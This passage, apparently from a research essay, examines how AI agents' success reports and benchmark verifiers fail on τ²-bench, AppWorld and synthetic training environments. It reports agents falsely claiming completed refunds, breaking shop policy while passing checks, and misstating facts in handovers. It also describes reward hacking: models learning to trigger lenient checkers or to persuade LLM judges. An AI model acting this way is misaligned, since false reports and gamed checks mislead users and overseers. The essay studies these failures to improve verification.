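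Advani therefore repeated the count on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email, payments and music. Its agents can write "success" or "fail" into a status field when they finish, so the label doesn't depend on how they phrase a message. Two of the four agent designs never wrote "fail", whatever the outcome, and Advani excluded them. The published counts for the other two imply this table:

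| Status the agent wrote | Check passed | Check failed |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 589 | 1,425 |
| Fail | 0 | 454 |

In the table, 75.8% of failures with an explicit status were false successes. A user may care more that 71% of these agents' reports of success were wrong, although all their reports of failure were right.

These figures come from old models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder), so they are weak evidence about current agents. The 75.8% also excludes 1,042 runs in which the same two designs stopped without writing a status. If all of those runs failed, false successes made up about 49% of all failures. With those runs excluded, the share fell from 88% on the easiest tasks to 70% on the hardest.

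### What misled the LLM judges

A company that uses an agent in its shop has no reference state for each conversation, so it might use an LLM judge to look for false reports. Advani tested five judges on a balanced sample of about 300 τ²-bench runs. Each judge output a yes or no on whether the agent had completed the task, along with its confidence in that answer. The suspicion score was the confidence if the answer was no, and one minus the confidence if it was yes.

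*AUROC* measures how well such scores separate two groups. It is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counting half:

```
AUROC = P(s_false > s_true) + ½ · P(s_false = s_true)
```

Suppose two false successes score 0.9 and 0.4, and two true successes score 0.6 and 0.2. Pairing each false success with each true one gives four pairs, and the false success scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

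No judge exceeded 0.65. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result with every kind of input:

| What the judge received | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| The whole run | 0.576 |
| The run without the agent's closing message | 0.640 |
| The run and a checklist of five criteria | 0.576 |
| Only the customer's requests, the tool calls and their results | 0.605 |
| The run, with an instruction to go through it turn by turn | 0.590 |
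| The run and the task's specification, with the expected actions | 0.632 |

Confident wording was one cause. Advani compared the judges' scores for false successes, such as an agent announcing a refund it hadn't made, with their scores for honest failures, in which the agent admitted that it had failed. Both groups had failed, so a judge that recognised failure equally well in both would have an AUROC of about 0.5. The actual values were between 0.18 and 0.30, which means that the judges usually rated the honest failures as more suspicious.

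The wording of the closing message can't explain most of the problem, because removing the message raised the best AUROC only from 0.576 to 0.640. Missing policy information doesn't fully explain it either. A judge without the airline's policy may not know that a cancellation was forbidden, but the judges in the last row of the table had the expected actions and could have compared them with the tool calls. The five judges, which include GPT-4o and o3-mini, are several releases behind current models, and newer ones may make that comparison more reliably.

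On AppWorld, the best judge reached an AUROC of only 0.54. Advani attributes this to judges taking long sequences of calls as a sign of success. But this test doesn't show that the judges failed to detect false success. It used 100 false successes and 100 honest failures, so the correct answer to "did the agent complete its task?" was no in all 200 cases. A perfect judge that gave this answer with the same confidence each time would have an AUROC of 0.5.

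### Why simple classifiers seemed to do better

Advani also trained simple text classifiers. They count the words and word pairs in a run, give less weight to those that occur in many runs, and learn from labelled examples which ones predict false success. When the training and test sets had no tasks in common, the classifiers reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on τ²-bench. A fine-tuned neural model did no better. The classifiers transferred poorly to a new domain. When they were trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse, their AUROC averaged between 0.67 and 0.70.

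The way the examples were chosen makes the task easier than it sounds. An example is labeled a false success only if it contains a completion phrase and no admission of failure, while the true successes include correct refusals and handovers to a human. A classifier can therefore get many pairs right by distinguishing claims of completion from refusals, without detecting which claims are false.

Two of Advani's controls also test whether the classifier merely relearned the labelling phrases. Removing its 30 most important features lowered the AUROC by only 0.001, and a version trained without the closing messages still reached 0.92. Both controls allowed the same task to appear in both training and testing, a setup in which the full classifier reached about 0.94. But a conversation that leads to a refusal differs from one that leads to a completed refund long before the last message, so a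 classifier could tell them apart without the closing messages. A fairer test would compare false successes only with true successes that also end in a claim.

On AppWorld, a classifier that used the sequence of calls scored 0.95. It too had to separate false successes from honest failures, so it was predicting which status the agent had written, and an operator can just read that. The score doesn't measure how well the classifier solves the harder problem of finding the 1,425 false reports among the 2,014 runs marked "success".

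A comparison of review workloads needs correcting as well. Advani reports that checking the most suspicious 10% of τ²-bench runs finds 72% of the false successes with the classifier but only 13% with the best judge. The share of flagged runs that really are false successes, known as *precision*, was 50% for the classifier and 58% for the judge. These numbers reveal how common false successes were in each sample:

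```
share of false successes = share flagged × precision / share found

classifier:  0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72 ≈ 7%
judge:       0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13 ≈ 45%
```

If 45% of a sample are false successes, a tenth of the sample can contain at most about 22% of them, so even a perfect judge could not have found 72% there. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false successes in this way, so this objection doesn't apply to the classifier's lead of 0.83 to 0.64, but the objection about how the examples were chosen still does.

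### When the agent is right and the check is wrong

All of these labels assume the state check is correct. If the reference state is wrong, an agent that does the right thing and truthfully reports it is labeled a false success. AppWorld's labels use a status field, so they don't depend on the agent's wording, but they still rely on the benchmark's own tests.

Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes used a loophole in an airline's policy. The policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, so the model upgraded the ticket to a higher cabin class first and then changed the flight. Because the check failed these runs, Advani's method would label a closing message such as "Your flight has been changed" a false success, even though the message would be accurate.

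Two sets of corrected tasks suggest how often this might happen. Anthropic corrected τ²-bench's airline tasks and reported scores for both the original and corrected versions. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) did the same for the airline and retail tasks of the original τ-bench. One of the retail answer keys it corrected exchanged a product for the identical product, although the shop's policy requires a different option. The last column below is the drop in the failure rate divided by the original failure rate.

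| Tasks corrected by | Domain | Model | Original score | Corrected score | Failures that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | airline | Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% | 59% |
| Anthropic | airline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% | 25% |
| Cuadron and colleagues | airline | GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 61% |
| Cuadron and colleagues | airline | Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 43% |
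| Cuadron and colleagues | airline | Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 18% |
| Cuadron and colleagues | retail | GPT-5 | 77.1% | 81.4% | 19% |
| Cuadron and colleagues | retail | Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.3% | 82.3% | 34% |
| Cuadron and colleagues | retail | Qwen3-Thinking | 64.3% | 66.9% | 7% |

Only some of these were correct runs that the check rejected. Cuadron and colleagues also clarified vague instructions, which they found in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks. Clearer instructions can improve the agent's behavior as well as make the verdict fairer.

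About 177 of the 616 false successes came from airline tasks and 421 from retail tasks. Applying the lowest and highest shares in the table to each domain would remove about 60 to 250 of the 616, or roughly 10% to 40%. The true number could lie outside this range. It would be higher if wrongly failed runs are especially likely to end in a claim of success, which seems plausible because the agent in such a run has done what the customer asked.

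It would be lower if many of the runs already used corrected tasks. Advani doesn't state which version of the tasks the runs used, but 78% of the airline runs passed. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that the faulty tasks capped scores at around 70%, which suggests that at least some corrections were in place. Settling the question would require regrading the 616 runs.

A check that passes a failed run can also hide an agent's false report of success. *Veritas* (2026) tested benchmark checks with near-misses, which are altered versions of a task's reference actions. On some τ²-bench tasks, the check caught an average of only 53% of each task's near-misses. If an agent made one of the uncaught errors and reported success, the run would count as a true success in Advani's data.

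### Passing runs that broke the rules

An agent can also reach the correct final state by breaking the shop's rules. Suppose the policy requires the agent to verify the customer's identity before issuing a refund. If it refunds order 17 without doing so, the final database is still correct. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call such a run a *corrupt success*. They report that 27% to 78% of passes on τ-bench are corrupt successes, depending on the model and the domain.

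State checks are bad at detecting skipped steps. Cuadron and colleagues found that for Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each missing or extra call that changed the state was associated with 96% lower odds of passing, compared with 19% for each missing or extra lookup. They conclude that failures come mainly from state-changing steps. But a check on the final state would tend to produce this pattern even if the skipped lookups were important, because skipping a lookup doesn't change the database.

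Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 judge every run. It received the policy, the task's reference solution and the full transcript, and had to identify the turn where each violation occurred. A run passes their stricter test only if:

```
U′ = U · I_pc · I_pf · I_ec · I_df · I_intent · I_qf = 1
```

U is the benchmark's own verdict, and every factor is either 0 or 1. The other six have these meanings:

- *I_pc*: the agent's actions complied with the policy.
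- *I_pf*: it described the policy correctly.
- *I_ec*: it did what it claimed to do.
- *I_df*: it reported data from the tools correctly.
- *I_intent*: it respected the customer's stated wishes.
- *I_qf*: it answered the customer's questions or explained why it didn't.

Three models attempted each task four times.

| Model | Domain | Passed the benchmark | Passed the stricter test | Passes with a violation |
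|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Under the benchmark's own verdict, Mistral beats Kimi in retail by 7 points. Under the stricter test it loses by 11.

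In one airline run, Mistral told a customer that a cabin upgrade would cost another $69. The customer agreed, and the agent then made a change that cost $209. The reference solution contained the same upgrade, paid with the same gift card, so the final state was correct. The check could not detect that the customer had agreed to a different price.

In another run, GPT-5 looked up a customer and found that their membership was "regular". But when it handed the case to a human colleague, it wrote in its summary that the customer was a Gold member, as the customer had falsely claimed. A human who trusted the summary might have paid compensation that the customer wasn't entitled to. The run passed because the database remained unchanged, as the reference required.

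In some runs, the agent passed only because the simulation ended before it could act. Mistral offered to move three passengers to business class for a total of $1,197, which was the price for one. The customer's message accepting the offer also contained the marker that ends the simulation, so Mistral never made the change and the database stayed unchanged, which was the correct outcome. GPT-5 was about to make a new booking for another customer when the simulation ended in the same way. Cao and colleagues consider that booking legitimate, but the database comparison would have failed it.

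False claims can occur in passing runs too. Advani describes false successes and corrupt successes as separate groups because false successes are failed runs and corrupt successes are passed runs. But if order 17 already has its refund, an agent could do nothing and then announce that it has just paid the $40. The claim would be false but the state check would pass, so a count of false claims that covers only failed runs would miss it.

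### How far the 27% to 78% can be trusted

Many of the violations counted as "corrupt success" are false statements, although the term suggests forbidden actions. In the airline tasks, GPT-5 flagged 131 of about 296 passing runs. The agent's actions broke policy in 50 of the flagged runs, or about 17% of all passing runs. Even those 50 include offers of compensation that the policy didn't allow and unnecessary transfers to a human. The other flagged runs contained only problems such as a wrong baggage allowance, an invented price or an unanswered question. Such errors can hurt a customer, but they don't show that the agent used forbidden actions to reach the final state.

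Advani's results may not apply to GPT-5's judging here, because the tasks differ. Advani's judges gave one overall verdict, usually without the reference solution, whereas GPT-5 had to point to a particular turn, which a person can check. Cao and colleagues read all 131 flagged airline runs and confirmed 124. Counting only the confirmed cases lowers the airline rates slightly, to about 25% for GPT-5, 35% for Kimi and 75% for Mistral.

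The evidence for retail is more limited. Reviewers confirmed 134 of 150 sampled judgements (89%). A program also found that the agent had made a call outside the reference solution in 155 of the 171 cases where GPT-5 reported a harmful, forbidden action. But an extra call isn't necessarily forbidden, especially when the reference has errors.

These checks measure how often a flagged violation was real, but not how many violations GPT-5 missed. Nobody reviewed the runs it cleared, so the true violation rates could be higher. This matters most for GPT-5's own runs, which had the lowest violation rate. If a model tends to overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself, part of GPT-5's lead would come from judging its own runs. Having a second model judge the same runs would help test this.

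The result also depends on which rules count. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) looked for procedural violations in 58 τ²-bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had received a perfect score, and found at least one in 48 of them (83%). But the most common violation in its Claude runs, with 449 of 723 instances, was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. The benchmark's instructions forbid this, but it would hardly matter to a customer waiting for a $40 refund. A test that fails a run for any violation treats this the same as paying the refund without checking who asked for it, which is a much more serious breach.

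## Combining the state diff with a judge that reads the run

Neither the state diff nor the trajectory is enough on its own. A careful agent and one that did nothing can both leave an empty diff, and a trajectory can look successful even though a refund went to the wrong order. One proposed fix is to give both to a language model and have it judge whether the agent succeeded.

Wang, Xu and colleagues built such a verifier for training (*Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Their system, Agent World Model, has 10,000 tasks and 1,000 artificial environments, including shops, music services and travel sites. The language model GPT-5 wrote all the tasks and environments. The average environment has about 2,000 lines of code and 35 tools. Each environment keeps its state in a database file, so the software can easily compare the state before and after a run.

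### From two databases to four verdicts

For the refund of order 17, the verifier would work like this:

1. Before any agent runs, GPT-5 reads the task and the full contents of the initial database. It writes a short program for this one task and describes in words what success and failure would look like.
2. After the run, the program reads the initial and final databases. It returns a set of signals, for example that order 17 had no refund before and has one for $40 now, and that its status changed to "refunded".
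3. GPT-5, now acting as an LLM judge, receives the task, the trajectory, the program, the descriptions and the signals.
4. The judge returns one of four verdicts, and the training software converts it into a reward.

| Verdict | Meaning | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | the agent carried out every required step, and the database confirms it | 1.0 |
| Partially Completed | the agent made some progress, or the database shows unfinished work | 0.1 |
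| Agent Error | the agent made a mistake or didn't follow the instruction | 0 |
| Environment Error | a fault in the server or environment blocked the agent | 0 |

The judge makes the final decision. Its prompt includes a warning that the signals may be empty or wrong and the instruction "Do not fully rely on them." By contrast, in Pysklo and colleagues' Agent-Diff, no language model affects the pass-or-fail verdict.

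Wang and colleagues argue that checking with code alone is too brittle because it assumes that the state always shows whether the task succeeded. This is a concern in their own environments. GPT-5.1 reviewed a sample of 100 and found at least one bug in 74% of them, although many of the bugs affect only a few tools or unusual inputs.

The generated programs can have faults too. In a published example, the agent has to add the song "Blinding Lights" to a playlist. The main signal is true only if the song is in the final playlist and wasn't in the initial one. If the song was already there, the signal is false even though the user has what they asked for. The program also returns the song counts before and after and a list of new songs, but not the whole playlist, so the judge would have to learn from the trajectory that the song was already there.

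The boundaries between the verdicts are also unclear. Suppose the agent refunds order 17 but forgets to update the status. The run fits Partially Completed because the agent made some progress, but it also fits Agent Error because the agent's own mistake left the instruction unfulfilled. The prompt ranks Agent Error above Partially Completed, so a judge could reasonably give this run either 0 or 0.1.

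### Three published cases

Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with three runs.

In one, the user asks about the bids on an item, and the agent retrieves the full bid history and summarises it. The program calculates the correct statistics from the database, and the judge marks the agent's answer as matching them. The task requires no change to the database, so the diff itself contributes nothing. The verifier works because its program can also query the database for the right answer.

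In another case, the agent tries to create a routine and runs into a fault in the environment. The database is the same before and after the run, so a program that requires a change would fail it. According to Wang and colleagues, the trajectory shows an idempotent success, meaning that nothing more was needed, and the judge returns Completed.

That verdict is right only if the routine already existed with the correct contents. If it didn't, the user still has no routine, and the judge has turned a correct rejection into a false pass. A better program could settle this without a judge by testing the postcondition that the final database contains the routine. Testing the postcondition would also fix the playlist example.

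In the remaining case, a tool-calling error leads the agent to create a duplicate of an existing event. The agent then adds a session to the duplicate instead of the event the user meant. Each call succeeds, so a judge with only the trajectory might accept the run. The program's signals show that the intended event hasn't changed, so the combined verifier catches the mistake, as code alone would have.

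The combined check therefore does better than code alone on the routine, and better than a judge alone on the duplicate event. But three chosen examples can't show how often the judge corrects the program and how often it overrules a program that was right.

### Agents trained with each verifier

Wang and colleagues also compared the methods by using them to train agents, with GRPO on Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They trained three versions of each model. One got its rewards from a judge that read only the trajectory, another from code that examined the database changes and the final answer, and the third from the combined verifier. The table also includes the models before this training.

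| Model | Verifier | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench, one attempt | τ²-bench, four attempts | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | none (untrained) | 54.92 | 15.83 | 34.89 | 6.15 |
| 4B | judge only | 51.92 | 15.65 | 35.97 | 6.70 |
| 4B | code only | 55.66 | 14.93 | 32.01 | 6.15 |
| 4B | combined | 64.50 | 22.57 | 43.89 | 6.70 |
| 8B | none (untrained) | 53.83 | 26.44 | 50.72 | 6.70 |
| 8B | judge only | 55.46 | 26.44 | 52.52 | 10.62 |
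| 8B | code only | 60.00 | 29.59 | 52.88 | 5.59 |
| 8B | combined | 65.94 | 33.45 | 55.40 | 11.17 |
| 14B | none (untrained) | 61.25 | 36.69 | 55.40 | 8.38 |
| 14B | judge only | 65.44 | 31.03 | 55.76 | 10.62 |
| 14B | code only | 65.04 | 29.50 | 53.60 | 8.38 |
| 14B | combined | 70.18 | 39.03 | 57.19 | 12.29 |

BFCLv3 is the third version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, and MCP-Universe is a set of tasks that use real online tools. The column for four attempts shows the share of tasks the agent solved at least once.

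The combined verifier has the best score in every comparison except one, a tie with the judge-only version for the 4B model on MCP-Universe. Its lead on that benchmark is small for the larger models. The scores are consistent with a benchmark of 179 tasks, which would mean the combined version solved one more task than the judge-only version at 8B and three more at 14B. Its lead is much larger on BFCLv3, where it beats the better alternative by about 5 to 9 points.

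The table doesn't support Wang and colleagues' description of judge-only verification as the weakest of the three. The judge-only agent beats the code-only agent in 8 of the 12 comparisons, including all three on MCP-Universe. The code-only agent does better mainly on BFCLv3 with the two smaller models.

Training the 14B model with the judge alone or code alone lowered the share of τ²-bench tasks it solved on one attempt, from 36.69% to 31.03% with the judge and 29.50% with code. Training with the combined verifier raised it to 39.03%.

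These scores measure the trained agents' performance, and nobody compared the verifiers' verdicts with independent labels. The combined verifier may have produced better agents because its verdicts were more accurate, but its rewards also differed. The paper defines a reward of 0.1 for partial completion only for the combined verifier, while code alone gave either 1 or 0.

A reward of 0.1 sounds too small to matter, but GRPO can amplify it. GRPO calculates an *advantage* for each run in a group, which here has 16 runs:

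```
advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation
```

A positive advantage makes the agent's actions in that run more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose all 16 runs fail, but one of them makes partial progress. With code alone, every reward is 0 and the group provides no signal. With partial credit, the rewards are one 0.1 and fifteen zeros:

```
mean                = 0.00625
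standard deviation  ≈ 0.0242
advantage           = (0.1 − 0.00625) / 0.0242 ≈ +3.87
```

A complete success among fifteen failures would also get +3.87, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward. In such a group, GRPO reinforces partial progress as strongly as it would reinforce a success.

This could have mattered often, because each of the three models left between 24% and 28% of its tasks unsolved throughout training. On those tasks, an accurate code-only verifier would give the same verdict to a run that came close and one that achieved nothing. (Runs with badly formatted tool calls got −1 under a separate rule, so rewards still differed within some groups of runs on these tasks.) Partial credit could therefore explain part of the combined verifier's lead even if that verifier's judgements of complete success were no better. The paper isn't fully consistent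 about whether partial credit counted towards the reward, since one caption calls the two-way verdict, Completed or not, the actual reward signal.

### A consistent judge can be wrong

As evidence that the judge is reliable, Wang and colleagues had three models each judge the same 100 trajectories five times, with access to the program's signals. The figures are for the two-way verdict.

| Judge | Pairs of verdicts that agree | Trajectories with at least one dissenting verdict |
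|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.5% | 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.8% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.1% | 23.7% |

The last column is the paper's reward flip rate, the percentage of trajectories for which the five verdicts weren't unanimous. It was 9.2% for GPT-5.1, but the share of individual verdicts that changed was lower, since a trajectory counts even if only one of its five verdicts differs.

This measures repeatability, so a judge that accepted every run would agree with itself 100% of the time. The figures don't measure whether GPT-5.1 and Claude reached the same verdict, because Wang and colleagues define the pairs as repeated trials and report them separately for each judge. They nonetheless cite high agreement between models as a sign that the verdicts capture real task completion. Even if the models did agree, they could be making the same error, such as trusting the same faulty signal.

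*ARE* (2025) comes closer to measuring accuracy. It describes a platform of simulated phone apps with a verifier that compares the agent's writes with a reference list. Code checks that fields such as record numbers match exactly, and a language model compares only flexible text, such as the wording of an email. For the refund, code would check the order number and the amount, and the model would decide whether a differently worded reason is acceptable.

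People labelled 450 trajectories with the correct verdict. The baseline was a judge that received all the agent's actions and the criteria in one prompt. Both methods used Llama 3.3 70B.

| Method | Agreement with labels | Accepted runs that were correct | Correct runs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 72% | 53% | 83% |
| Code and judge | 98% | 99% | 95% |

The figures imply that the judge alone accepted about a third of the bad runs, while the hybrid accepted fewer than 1%. This is good evidence that code can correct a permissive judge. It tests Agent World Model only indirectly, because the code in *ARE* compares actions rather than database snapshots, and its judge can't overrule a failed exact match. The labels also follow the verifier's own rules, so, for example, a message sent through a different app from the one in the reference counts as a failure even if it reaches the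 right person.

### What a false fail does to a group of runs

Suppose an agent attempts the refund 16 times and succeeds in 8. If the verdicts are correct, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5. Each success therefore has an advantage of +1 and each failure has an advantage of −1.

Now the verifier wrongly fails four of the successes, perhaps because the agent worded the reason for the refund differently. The mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.433.

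| Runs | Advantage with correct verdicts | Advantage with four false fails |
|---|---|---|
| 4 successes that the verifier accepts | +1 | +1.73 |
| 4 successes that the verifier rejects | +1 | −0.58 |
| 8 real failures | −1 | −0.58 |

Training now discourages the four wrongly failed runs exactly as much as the real failures, and it reinforces the other four successes more strongly than before. If those four successes differ from the wrongly failed runs only in the wording of the reason, the agent learns to prefer that wording.

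Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of such errors, mostly on mathematics and programming. They summarise a verifier's errors with one number:

```
J = 1 − (share of bad runs accepted) − (share of good runs rejected)
```

A perfect verifier has J = 1. In the example, the verifier rejects half of the good runs and accepts no bad ones, so J is 0.5. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that, under GRPO, the average advantage of good runs exceeds that of bad runs by J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. In the example, this gap is 0.5/0.433, or about 1.15, compared with 2 when the verdicts are correct. The agent still learns the right behaviour, but more slowly. At J = 0 there is no learning signal, and below 0 the agent learns the wrong behaviour.

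A badly specified state check can produce a negative J on a particular task. Suppose order 17 has already been refunded, but the check requires a new refund record. In eight runs the agent finds the existing refund and stops, and in the other eight it pays the customer again. The check rejects every good run and accepts every bad one, so J is −1 and training reinforces the duplicate payment. A judge that reads the trajectory could prevent this if it relies on the trajectory when the signals conflict with it.

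If all 16 runs had stopped correctly, all would have scored 0 and the agent would have learned nothing from them. The same faulty check can therefore be harmless at one stage of training and harmful at another, depending on how the agent behaves.

### Errors an agent can learn to cause

Models can tolerate many random errors in their training rewards. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions while training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. Its score on a standard test still rose from about 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

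False passes seem to do more damage than false fails. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model after adding errors to the verdicts. The model's average score over six benchmarks was 48.4 with the original verdicts, 47.8 with 10% false fails, and 46.8 with 10% false passes. Both losses are small, but the error rates were low and the errors were added at random.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate, because an agent can learn to cause a false pass that has a regular trigger but not one that occurs at random. In one experiment, a checker accepted any answer that contained the word "python". A model trained with it got 0.6% of the problems right, compared with 85.6% after training with a clean checker. In another, an LLM judge accepted empty introductory phrases, and 94% of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:".

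An agent could fool the combined verifier because the judge reads text that the agent writes and may overrule the state diff. For example, an agent that fails to refund order 17 could learn to claim that the refund already existed. If the judge accepted the claim, the agent would earn a full reward without doing the work. Requiring a tool response that shows the existing refund would make this harder. *ARE* reports that an agent exploited the verifier during training, and that the developers then added a check on the agent's messages.

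If a check that uses only code accepts an empty diff, an agent can pass it by doing nothing, but clever wording can't affect how the code reads the database.

Correcting the rewards for estimated error rates is unlikely to solve the problem. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates the rates of false passes and false fails on a small labelled set and adjusts the training signal. It assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the run was good or bad. State checks break this assumption when they misjudge particular kinds of task, such as those where the goal already holds before the run. Gupta and Joshi report that one such correction failed on wrong labels that matched the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates.

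They also write that no training studies of verification for agents exist yet. Agent World Model partly fills this gap, but it doesn't measure its verifiers' errors. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested the accuracy of judges on 931 human-labelled phone-app trajectories, then trained agents with some of those judges. More accurate judges produced better agents, but this result comes from one training environment, where the judges worked mainly from screenshots.

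### An environment error still counts against the agent

Wang and colleagues present the Environment Error verdict as a way to deal with faulty environments, but it gives the same reward as Agent Error. That reward is 0, which isn't neutral under GRPO.

Suppose again that 8 of 16 runs would have succeeded, but a server fault stops four of those eight. The judge correctly labels all four as environment errors, but their reward is still 0. The group therefore has four ones and twelve zeros, and the blocked runs get an advantage of −0.58. This has the same effect on training as four false fails, even though every verdict is right this time.

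Another training rule can keep a run from reaching the judge. When a tool returns a server error, the software immediately ends the run with a reward of 0, and only runs that end normally go to the judge. If the fault in the routine example had been a server error during training, the run would have received 0 and the judge could not have returned Completed.

The usual remedy is to mask the blocked runs, which means leaving them out of both the group and the update. In the example, 12 runs would remain, 4 of them successful. The successes would have an advantage of +1.41 and the failures −0.71. The paper doesn't describe this step. The loss mask it mentions only selects which parts of a conversation the model learns from.

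The documentation for the released software, Hugging Face's *Agent World Model*, doesn't mention masking either. Its default rewards are 1.0 for a completed task, 0.1 for an incomplete one, and 0 for a server error or timeout, so an agent gets less for a server error than for failing the task. If 15 runs in a group of 16 fail and a server error stops the other, each failed run gets an advantage of +0.26 and the stopped run gets −3.87. Users can change the default rewards, but no fixed reward for server errors is neutral in every group, because the mean reward varies between groups.

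About 4% of the training runs hit an environment error. If these errors were independent, nearly half of all groups of 16 runs would contain at least one. But they probably cluster, since Wang and colleagues attribute most of them to specific agent behaviours, such as sending input that the environment's code doesn't handle.

That also makes masking risky. Like excluding crashed runs from a benchmark score, masking could let an agent benefit from causing the error. A run that was going to fail would have an advantage of −0.71, but the agent could avoid that penalty by crashing the server first. Masking is safest for faults that the agent couldn't have caused, such as a server that never started.

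### What the state adds to the trajectory

The text-only judges that Advani tested did little better than chance, even with the list of expected actions. They had to work out from a long series of calls what the database finally contained. A diff gives the judge this information directly, and the trajectory can explain how it came about. For order 17, the two kinds of evidence complement each other like this:

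| Two runs to tell apart | Final database | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| The refund already exists. One agent checks and stops, the other does nothing | same | different |
| `create_refund` reports success in both runs but writes a record in only one | different | same |
| One agent refunds order 17, the other refunds order 71 by mistake | different | different, but only in the order number |
| The refund arrives a minute after the snapshot in one run and never in the other | same | same |

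The combined verifier has enough information to decide the cases in the first three rows. No judge can decide the case in the last row without waiting or reading the payment service's own records.

A judge that has the information may not use it. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested judges with and without access to the environment. Their software repeated the agent's actions to recreate the final state, which judges with access could then inspect with tools. They report F1, a score that combines the share of accepted runs that were correct with the share of correct runs that were accepted.

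| Tasks | GPT-5 mini without access | With access | DeepSeek V3.2 without access | With access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Files | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
| Databases | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |

Access helped in every category, but the gains were smallest for databases, the case closest to the shop, possibly because the trajectory of a database task already contains the commands and their results, whereas the effect of a mouse click is harder to infer. The database scores are also less impressive than they look, because about half of the runs were correct and a judge that accepted every run would have an F1 of about 67.

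These judges had to decide what to inspect, while Agent World Model gives its judge the relevant changes. That could make the task easier, but the judge then depends on a generated program to choose the right changes.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Testing whether state evidence improves the judge's verdicts requires runs whose correct verdicts are known. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) creates them by introducing one fault into a correct run in a simulated support desk, so each faulty run is paired with a correct one. Mohammadi then subtracts the share of correct runs that the judge rejects from the share of faulty runs that it rejects.

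This subtraction matters because a judge can reject faulty runs without detecting the faults. A judge that received only the request and the final reply rejected between 34% and 76% of the runs with faults that left the reply unchanged. It had exactly the same input for the correct twins and rejected them just as often, so the difference was zero. The judge's instructions also affected the score. A judge that received every step but was told to assess only the reply scored +0.69 on such faults, and one told to check each step scored a perfect +1.00.

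An experiment on the shop could combine this method with the training comparison:

1. Create pairs of correct and faulty runs. The faults should include a duplicate refund, a refund for the wrong order, and a false claim that the refund already existed. Some of the correct runs should leave the database unchanged.
2. Give one judge the trajectory alone, then the trajectory with its diff, and finally the trajectory with a diff from a different run. The instructions must stay the same. If the judge really uses the diff, the wrong one should make its verdicts worse.
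3. Run the code-only check on the same pairs, and report false passes and false fails separately for each fault.
4. Train agents with each verifier, using only rewards of 1 and 0 and masking the same environment errors for all. Repeat the training several times from different random starting points.
5. Repeat the training with partial credit for every verifier, including a version of the code that awards it.
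6. Test the finished agents with an independent check, and measure the verifiers' errors again on the runs these agents produce.

If the combined verifier's advantage comes from more accurate verdicts, it should make fewer errors in steps 2 and 3 and still produce the best agents in step 4. If the advantage comes mainly from partial credit, most of it should disappear in step 4, and the other verifiers should catch up in step 5. The last step would also show whether an agent had learned to persuade the judge to ignore the database, which a test on runs collected before training can't detect.
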